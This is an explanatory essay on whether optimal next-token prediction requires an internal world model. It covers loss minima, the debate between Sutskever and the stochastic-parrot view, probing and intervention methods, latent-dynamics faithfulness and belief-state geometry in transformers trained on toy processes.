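# Does optimal prediction require an internal world model? The argument and the evidence from toy domains

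## Prediction tasks, hidden states and toy worlds

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Developers train the network on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The same method works on any kind of sequence, including the moves of a board game, the turns of a taxi route or the successive positions of a planet.

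The mechanism that produced each of these sequences is its *generating process*. For a game record, this is players moving pieces under rules, and for a list of turns, it is a drive through real streets. The *world state* is the condition of the generating process at a given moment, such as the position of every piece on the board. The network receives only the tokens. Researchers disagree about whether a network that predicts the tokens very well must reconstruct the world state internally and update it as the generating process does. The answer affects how far anyone should trust such a network in situations that its training data never contained.

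### Cross-entropy and its minimum

Training needs a score, and the usual one is the *cross-entropy loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the data. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that gave the right token probability 1 pays nothing, one that gave it 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 pays two. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the loss for predictions from the previous *n* tokens as

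$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\right]$$

where *q* is the model's probability and the average runs over sequences from the true distribution. The lowest value this can take is the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities.

The proof is short. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the main step for whole sequences, and it works the same way for a single token. Fix one context, and let *p* be the true probabilities of the next token and *q* the model's. Adding and subtracting log *p* gives

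$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } KL(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The model does not affect the entropy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it equals zero only if *q* and *p* agree on every token. Both facts follow from the inequality log *t* ≤ *t* − 1, where log is the natural logarithm and equality holds only at *t* = 1, by setting *t* = *q*/*p* and averaging over *p*. Therefore, only the true probabilities reach the minimum.

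Averaging the identity over contexts shows that the true conditional distribution is the *optimal predictor*, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains. The average weights each context by how often it occurs, so the model's predictions in contexts that never occur don't affect the loss.

A process small enough to work out by hand comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. It emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1), and then starts again, which gives strings like 011010011. The world state is the step that comes next, and no token announces it. Someone who knows the step pays nothing on the two fixed tokens and one bit on the coin flip, or 1/3 of a bit per token on average. That is the entropy of the process, so nobody can do better. Predictors that look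 at less of the past pay more, even when they make the best possible use of what they see:

| What the predictor looks at | Loss (bits per token) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies of 0 and 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| The last token | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| The last two tokens | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The last three tokens | 0.333 | 0 |

After a single 0, the next token is 1 two thirds of the time, because a 0 comes from the fixed step more often than from the coin. After 00, the next token is certainly 1. After 10, it could be either, since the coin might have produced the 1 or the 0. Any three tokens in a row determine which step comes next. To reach the minimum loss, a predictor must also have the right probabilities for the coin. If it tracks the step perfectly but assigns 0 a probability of 0.8 on each flip, its average loss per flip is 1.32 bits instead of 1, and the extra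 0.32 is the divergence.

A predictor must therefore respond differently at the three steps to reach a loss of 1/3 of a bit. It could use a counter that advances with the process, or a table that lists the six three-token strings that can occur and the right prediction after each. Both achieve the same loss. The loss determines the optimal predictor's outputs on every context that occurs, but not how a network computes them.

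Outside such small cases, nobody knows the minimum in advance, so researchers estimate it from how the loss falls as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted the loss of transformers on images, video and mathematics problems as a constant plus a term that shrinks steadily as model size and computing power increase. They read the constant ("irreducible loss") as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term ("reducible loss") as the divergence. This reading assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept doing better even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling, which shows that a small remaining excess can matter.

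### Understanding or parroting

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the strong view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether a system that learns to imitate people could surpass them. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He reasoned that a network can compress the statistics of text only by working out what in the world gives rise to them. People write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor could deduce those too. He also argued that such a network could guess what a person far more able than anyone alive would do.

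That statement makes two claims, one about what the network contains and one about what it can do beyond its data. The second needs separate support because the loss doesn't constrain the network's predictions in contexts that never occur. Shai and colleagues call the intuition behind the first natural but not formal. Sutskever also spoke of predicting "well", while the proof above concerns a perfect predictor.

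The opposing view got its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how such sequences combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They denied that its text rests on any intent to communicate or on "any model of the world". They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model receives only the forms. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) returns to a thought experiment from a 2020 paper with Koller, in which an intelligent octopus has access only to the form of messages and so learns only patterns in form. Bender still held this view in 2026, telling El Español in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* that people imagine a mind behind the text where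 none exists.

The parrot view makes several denials, and some could be right while others are wrong. A network could lack intent, and a mind of any kind, and still represent the position of every chess piece in its internal numbers. The denial that a network has a model of the world is the easiest to test by looking inside one. The argument from form is also weakest here, because patterns in form can depend on the world state. In the coin-flip process, for example, three tokens are enough to work out the step, although no token stands for it. Bender could fairly reply that the step *is* a pattern in form, and in so small a world the two descriptions may be equivalent. The two sides disagree about what it takes to compute the statistics, so calling a network's output "just statistics" settles little. The optimal predictor reproduces the statistics exactly, and Sutskever granted in the same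 interview that prediction is statistics.

The idea of an internal model is much older than language models. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carrying a small-scale model of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a simulated tabletop of blocks. These models did not scale to more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea, since a network might build up a model of its surroundings in training without anyone writing one. Researchers knew that SHRDLU contained a model of the blocks because a programmer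 had put it there, but they have to examine a trained network to find out whether it contains a model. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine judged that the language models of the time had mostly learned "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb.

### Looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number, called its *activation*. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends, so any representation of the world state during a prediction would have to be a pattern in the activations.

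How the activations carry information about the past depends on the type of network. A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, a vector, as its memory. At each token it computes a new vector from the old one and the token, using the same function every time:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Everything it retains about the past has to fit into that vector. This arrangement resembles the generating process, which also moves from one state to the next.

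A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token position instead of a single running memory, and passes all of these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, a small network then processes the vector at each position, and both add their results to the existing vector. This accumulating vector is the *residual stream*. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a computer memory that attention heads read from and write to. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer with eight layers cannot work through a sixty-move game one move per layer. If it represents the board at all, it must compute the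 board in some more parallel way.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the matrix *W* and vector *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to the quantity, where *a* is the vector of activations. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe on a small transformer to recover its belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. A flexible enough probe can fit patterns that are not really there, so they ran controls. They fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe no longer worked.

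Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Following earlier philosophical work, they require three things before crediting a network with a representation. The activations must carry the information, which is the only condition a probe tests. They must also influence the network's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the network must be able to get the matter wrong.

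To test for influence, a researcher performs an *intervention*, changing the activations and observing the output. The crudest intervention is to switch units off, but the results are hard to interpret because a single unit often helps represent several things. Activation patching is more precise. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, a model completes a sentence about the capital of France and the researcher stores its activations. The researcher then gives the model the same sentence about Germany, but replaces one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers Paris, that component carries information that the model uses.

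An intervention can also test whether a model makes a specific, predicted error. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues altered the activations of the language model BERT so that a word was wrongly represented as inside or outside a relative clause. They then tested whether the model's subject-verb agreement errors shifted in the direction that grammar predicts. The equivalent for a board game is to change the contents of one square in the network's activations and check whether its predicted moves become the legal ones for the altered board.

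### Why researchers use toy domains

All of these methods need something to compare the network with, and ordinary text rarely provides it. A probe needs the true world state as its target, and nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article. A *toy domain* is a small artificial world whose states and rules the experimenter knows completely, such as a game of Othello or a simulated planet. Its first advantage is that the experimenter can compute the true state after every token.

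The optimum is just as hard to determine for real text. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so counting how often each token follows each context soon becomes infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use the losses of trained models as upper bounds on the entropy of a collection of short children's stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Henighan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the largest language models of the day gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. Without knowing that entropy, we can't tell how much of a model's loss comes from the unpredictability of the text and how much from the model's shortcomings. In the coin-flip process, we can, because the minimum loss is exactly 1/3 of a bit and any excess comes from the network.

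A toy domain also lets the experimenter choose which data the network is trained on and which it is only tested on. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers on strings from artificial grammars, partly because this gave them exact access to the process that generated the data. Their models predicted typical strings well but made errors on deeply nested ones. Such strings are rare under the grammar, so the errors barely affect the average loss. The researchers could find these errors by writing strings as deeply nested as they liked.

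The drawback is that toy models differ from the systems people use. Millière and Buckner note that toy transformers may differ from large language models in architectural details, training objective and data, as well as in size.

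## What counts as an internal world model

Two people who disagree about whether a network has a world model may be applying different tests. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the phrase means. Some researchers want a world model mainly for understanding the present situation, others mainly for predicting what comes next. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask for a system that takes a state and an action and simulates the next state, so that an agent can compare plans before acting. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only a representation of the current state, even if the network cannot predict how an action would change it.

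Four senses cover most of the usage, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Sense | What it requires | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following output | The network's predictions obey the rules of the world | A comparison of its outputs with the rules |
| Readable state | A simple probe can recover the world state from the activations | Probe accuracy on new inputs, with controls |
| Used state | The network computes its output from the represented state | Interventions that change the output as the rules predict |
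| Updated state | The represented state changes as the world does | A comparison of the network's own update with the state after a real change |

If a network uses or updates a state, that state must also be readable. Otherwise, meeting one of the four criteria doesn't guarantee meeting another. For example, a network can represent every piece on a board correctly and still output an illegal move if its later layers make poor use of the representation.

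### Correct outputs and the table of answers

Testing whether a network's output follows the rules takes only its predictions and the rules. For a network trained on game records, a researcher can supply thousands of openings and count the illegal moves it predicts. Li and colleagues would not accept even a perfect score as evidence of a world model. They point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. They add that disputes about world models are about how a system works, often because people want to know whether its performance will hold up beyond the test data.

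The table of answers can also pass the stronger tests if they are carelessly designed. Suppose a network had one unit for every possible sequence of moves, and only the unit for the current sequence was active. A linear probe could recover the board perfectly by storing, for each unit, the board that its sequence leads to. Switching off the active unit and switching on another would change the predicted moves to the correct ones for the second unit's board.

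Better tests can distinguish the table from a world model. A probe fitted on 80% of the units would not generalize to the rest, because nothing in the activations relates one unit to another. The same probe could be fitted to randomly assigned boards as easily as to the real ones. A researcher also could not alter one square without changing the others, because no part of the activations represents a single square.

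### Why probe accuracy misleads

Li and colleagues define a readable state as follows. Let *w* be the condition of the world, *z*(*w*) the activations that it produces in the network, and *φ*(*w*) a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of each square. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* satisfies, at least approximately,

$$g(z(w)) = \varphi(w)$$

Here *g* is the probe, and in most experiments "simple" means linear. The description *φ* must also be simple, or at least understandable to a person. Without these limits any model would satisfy the definition, since one could pick any *g* and call its output the description.

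The limit on *g* matters a great deal for games because the list of moves determines the board. A probe powerful enough to play through the moves could compute the board itself from any activations that preserve the list, even if the model had not computed it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly given one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it wherever it appeared. The activations cannot encode these labels in advance, so a probe has to memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap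 between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural one. Cutting the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

A control has to preserve the regularity that a probe might exploit. In many board games, the number of moves played predicts a good deal about the board, because later boards are fuller. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicted the probe's target label. One of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves that regularity intact. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

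Sometimes the state is easy to recover from the network's input alone. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input. This criterion can exclude even a state that no single observation reveals. For example, two photographs of a planet taken a known time apart nearly determine its velocity, although one photograph does not show it. More generally, a theorem of Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of a system's full *n*-dimensional state. A researcher who found such a copy inside a network might be looking at the input data in another form.

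In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran this kind of check on a well-known result by Gurnee and Tegmark. They had recovered the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the activations of the language model Llama-2, and had described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words each word tends to appear near. These explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 87% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Using a separate vector for each Wikipedia article raised the share to 79% and matched Llama-2 on death years.

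Barenholtz matched each name to the right article beforehand, which gave the article vectors an advantage, since Llama-2 had to infer which place or person a name meant. Llama-2 was more precise, with half its predictions within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding cannot settle whether language models have models of the world when word associations already support so much decoding.

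By the same reasoning, Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output either. If developers train a network to report whether a review is favourable, we should expect to find that information inside it.

### Whether the network uses the state

A network can also carry information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.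 When the same design started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%, still above chance.

Language models give more direct evidence that a system can have information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

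A network can also use information that probes have trouble recovering. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count shapes. They took a middle-layer vector for one shape in an image with two shapes and transplanted it into an image where that shape stood alone. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only weakly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these vectors with more than 90% accuracy, so a researcher who used only probes would have picked those layers. Yet transplanting the vectors there had no effect. The network takes its answer from a separate summary vector, which had apparently settled by then.

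Li and colleagues call a represented state *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. They illustrate the difference with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable text, depending on the value chosen. The unit is therefore causal but far from causally complete, because the tone of a review does not determine its next character.

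An intervention has to produce the particular change that the represented state implies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers forced an activation pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern influences the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the pattern to get facts about the bridge right. Evidence of that use would come closer to the standard set by Beckmann and Queloz, who hold, much as Millière and Buckner do, that the way a model exploits a representation must explain its success. A successful edit to one square of a represented board would meet that standard much better.

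Interventions need limits for the same reason that probes do. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. It also reports maps that passed the test perfectly on language models with random weights. The task was to name the right person at the end of sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which no untrained model can do. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence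 suggests that they don't always.

### Whether the state changes as the world does

An accurate and useful representation of the present board still leaves open whether the network can get from this board to the next one. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, supply a definition for systems that have two learned parts. An encoder turns observations into an internal vector, called a latent state, and a dynamics function predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. Write *F* for the true rule by which the world changes, *F̂* for the learned dynamics function, and *r*(*s*) for the vector that the encoder produces when the world is in state *s*. The model is *faithful* if

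$$\hat{F}(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

and if *r* gives different vectors to different states.

The equation compares two ways of computing a vector, which give the same result in a faithful model. If a hanging pendulum is pushed, one way is to let it swing and then encode where it ends up. The other is to encode the hanging pendulum and let the learned function predict the effect of the push. Different states must also get different vectors. Without that requirement, the encoder could map every state to one vector that the learned function never changes, and the system would satisfy the equation perfectly without representing anything.

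Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use *latent rollout consistency* to measure how closely a system satisfies the equation. They encode the start of a recorded episode, then apply the learned function repeatedly to its own predictions for a fixed number of steps, using the recorded actions. They compare the result with the encoding of what happened. A score of 100% means exact agreement, and 0% means the prediction was no better than the average over episodes. They use probes to check separately that the vectors distinguish states, though good decoding cannot guarantee this.

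Their control experiment, which involved no learned model, shows why probes alone were not enough. A planner had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart, using the true simulator as its dynamics function and the true state as its internal vector. The researchers then added random noise to the simulator's transitions. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level because the vector was the state, but the planner's predictions were wrong, and its reward fell along with rollout consistency. In a variant with exact transitions and a noisy encoder, consistency collapsed, while decoding stayed accurate and the reward could stay high.

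Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three existing systems. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting reward, and TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, and a planner uses it afterwards. The tasks were deliberately easy: swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), swinging up the pole on the cart (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each system learned either from the true state or from images. Some of the CartPole results were:

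| System | Input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were fairly good or almost worthless. LeWM made accurate predictions from images and velocities but failed at the task, possibly because a swing-up takes longer than 30 steps. Good control and an accurate model of the dynamics can therefore each occur without the other.

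Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, since LeWM came very close on CartPole when it received the true state (in a version they built because the original accepts only images). The failures are clearest for systems that learn from images, partly because a single image doesn't show velocity. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities alongside its usual three images raised its ten-step consistency from 29.6% to 80.8%. But missing information doesn't fully explain the failures. When the researchers passed the true state through an invertible function, which scrambles it without losing information, LeWM solved the task with up to one layer of scrambling and failed with two or three.

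DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are control systems, and their results do not carry over directly to networks that only predict sequences. They train for reward, so a good controller may make up for a poor dynamics function. Their designers also gave each system a separate dynamics function that a researcher can run on its own.

We can apply the definition to a network trained on game records by treating the next move as the action, but we then have to find the update inside the network. In a recurrent network, a natural candidate is the function that updates the memory vector. A transformer has no such function, so even if a probe finds the right board after every move, the transformer may have computed each board from the full list of moves without using the previous board. To help distinguish this recomputing from updating, a researcher could change one square in the board represented after move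 20 and check whether the change carries over to the board represented after move 21.

### Partial and unused states

Optimal prediction may not require the whole world state, so the definitions also have to handle a network that represents only part of it. Consider a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players choose empty squares at random until all nine are full, even if someone gets three in a row. To predict the next move, a network needs to know which squares are empty, but not who holds the others. It could therefore predict optimally by representing only the empty squares and crossing one off after each move.

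This representation is readable, used and updated correctly, but it isn't faithful to the full board, because boards with the same empty squares but different marks share a vector. It is perfectly faithful if we define the world state as the set of empty squares, so any claim about a world model has to specify the state being modelled. Even under that definition, the representation is neither learned nor emergent in Li and colleagues' terms, because the filled squares are simply the moves in the input and the empty ones are the possible next moves in the output. Othello is a better test because a move there can change the colour of pieces elsewhere on the board.

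A partial state can also be enough for the next prediction but not for later ones. Two chess positions may allow the same moves now but different moves after the same move is played. A network that represented only the currently legal moves would predict correctly now, but it could not work out the next set of legal moves from that representation alone.

The definitions also disagree about whether a state counts as a world model if it can be read from the network but the network doesn't use it. Such a state can satisfy Li and colleagues' basic definition, though not their causal one. It could even be faithful, because the equation for faithfulness doesn't include the output. An unused state is not evidence that good prediction requires a world model, since the network would predict just as well without it.

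Real networks will often fall between these cases. Li and colleagues allow a world model to be *local*, meaning it works only in some situations, and they suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. They also expect many networks to combine an approximate world model with heuristics, so the world model would explain only part of what those networks do.

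## What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

To predict random tic-tac-toe, a network has to track which squares are empty and can ignore who holds the rest. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives a general way to decide which facts about the past matter. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved its central theorems in *Computational Mechanics*, and many recent experiments on transformers start from them.

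### Belief states and their update

The theory treats the generating process as a *hidden Markov process*. Such a process is always in one of a set of states, which an observer cannot see. At every step it emits a token and moves to a new state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in. For each token *x*, a matrix lists these probabilities:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(\text{emit } x \text{ and move to state } j \mid \text{in state } i)$$

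Shai and colleagues note that this description fits any collection of token sequences, provided the process can have infinitely many states and doesn't have to settle into a steady pattern. But nobody could write down the matrices for ordinary text.

An observer who knows every matrix still has to work out which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is a row of probabilities *η*, one for each state. When the token *x* arrives, the belief changes to

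$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The top of the fraction has one entry per state, which is the probability of seeing *x* and ending up in that state. **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom adds these entries. Their sum is the probability that the observer gave to *x* before seeing it, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the update. Dividing by this sum makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

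For this reason, prediction is harder than generation. A program that generates the sequence has to remember only the current state, but a predictor must keep a probability for every state, even if it knows the rules perfectly. A process with very few states can give rise to a great many different sets of probabilities. A network trained on such sequences must learn the rules during training and then infer the current state afresh in every sequence it reads.

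### The Zero-One-Random process

The coin-flip process from the first section, which emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn, is known as Zero-One-Random. Suppose an observer knows the rules but starts watching at an unknown moment, so each of the three steps has probability 1/3. The first token is a 0. The probability of starting at the fixed 0 step and seeing a 0 is 1/3, and the probability of starting at the coin flip and seeing a 0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2, the observer now believes with probability 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. The coin flip cannot come next, because it always follows a 1.

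Repeating the calculation gives every belief state the observer can reach:

| Tokens seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to flip the coin | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After two tokens, only the sequence 10 leaves any doubt about the generator's step, and the third token removes it. The generator has three states, but the predictor needs seven belief states because the step can be uncertain during the first few tokens.

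At the start, after 10 and after 01, the chance of a 0 is the same 50%. The beliefs behind that number are quite different, and so are the futures they imply. These are the probabilities of the next two tokens:

| Tokens seen | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

After 01, for example, the next symbol is a coin flip and the one after it must be 0. After 10, the next two symbols cannot both be 0.

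### What the next token needs and what the whole future needs

Someone who had to predict a single token and then stop could treat these three situations as one. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines a summary of the past as sufficient in this limited sense if it determines the probabilities of the next token, and notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger condition that does not follow from it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the stronger condition to define a belief state *b*:

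$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid b_t) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

A belief state here is any sufficient statistic for the whole future, meaning all the tokens still to come. It need not be a set of probabilities over hidden states.

The smallest such summary groups two pasts together exactly when each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield call these groups *causal states* and prove that they are the minimal representation that allows optimal prediction. They work with infinitely long pasts, but the same grouping makes sense for short ones. *What Is a Macrostate* explains that, leaving aside cases of probability zero, any other grouping that keeps prediction optimal can only divide the causal states further. If a group contained two pasts with different probabilities for the future, both would get the same forecast, which would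 be wrong for at least one of them.

An optimal predictor can therefore ignore any part of the world state that never affects the tokens. If Zero-One-Random also included a coin toss at every step that had no effect on the tokens, a predictor wouldn't need the result and couldn't learn it from any amount of training data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov processes produce the same token statistics, so they expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest such process.

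Networks train on the next token only, so why would they keep what the whole future needs? For a recurrent network there is a short proof. The probability of a stretch of future tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it:

$$\Pr(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+k} \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(x_{t+i} \mid \text{past}, x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+i-1})$$

A recurrent network computes each next-token probability from its memory vector at time *t* and the tokens since then, so two pasts that leave the same vector get the same predictions for every continuation. If the network predicts optimally after every possible sequence, pasts with different distributions over futures must therefore leave different vectors. In Zero-One-Random, a recurrent network that stored 10 and 01 identically could still predict the next token optimally. But if that token were a 0,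 the one after it would certainly be a 1 following 10 and a 0 following 01. The network could do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of one bit where an optimal predictor would have none.

The proof assumes perfect prediction, and a network that is only nearly optimal may blur some of these distinctions with little loss of accuracy. The proof also does not carry over directly to transformers. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens for each prediction, so it could in principle discard a distinction at one position and recompute it at the next. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize instead that the information about the whole future is present at each position across all the layers taken together.

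### Finding belief states in transformers

Their first test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with equal beliefs and sees an A becomes 85% confident of state A, and a second A raises this to 97%. If the second token is a B instead, the beliefs become 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. The observer never becomes certain, because any state can emit any token.

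A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token maps the whole set of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself nearer to one corner. Since there are three possible tokens, the set consists of three such copies, each made of three smaller ones, and so on. This fractal follows from the process and correct inference about it, so the researchers could draw it before training any model.

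They then trained a four-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict Mess3 tokens. A linear probe found a two-dimensional plane in the final layer where the activations formed the same fractal. In the shuffled-label control from the first section, the probe placed every activation at the centre of the triangle, so fitting 64 numbers to a target shape could not by itself have produced the fractal. The fractal was absent early in training and became sharper as the loss fell.

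Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long. The belief probe's error kept falling, roughly in step with the excess loss. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the error stopped falling, then rose and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so the network may have been converging to the closest approximation it could represent.

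Mess3 cannot show whether a network tracks anything beyond what it needs to predict the next token. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. The beliefs and the next-token probabilities therefore determine each other. Any network that outputs the right probabilities must contain the information in the fractal, though not necessarily in a form that a linear probe can read.

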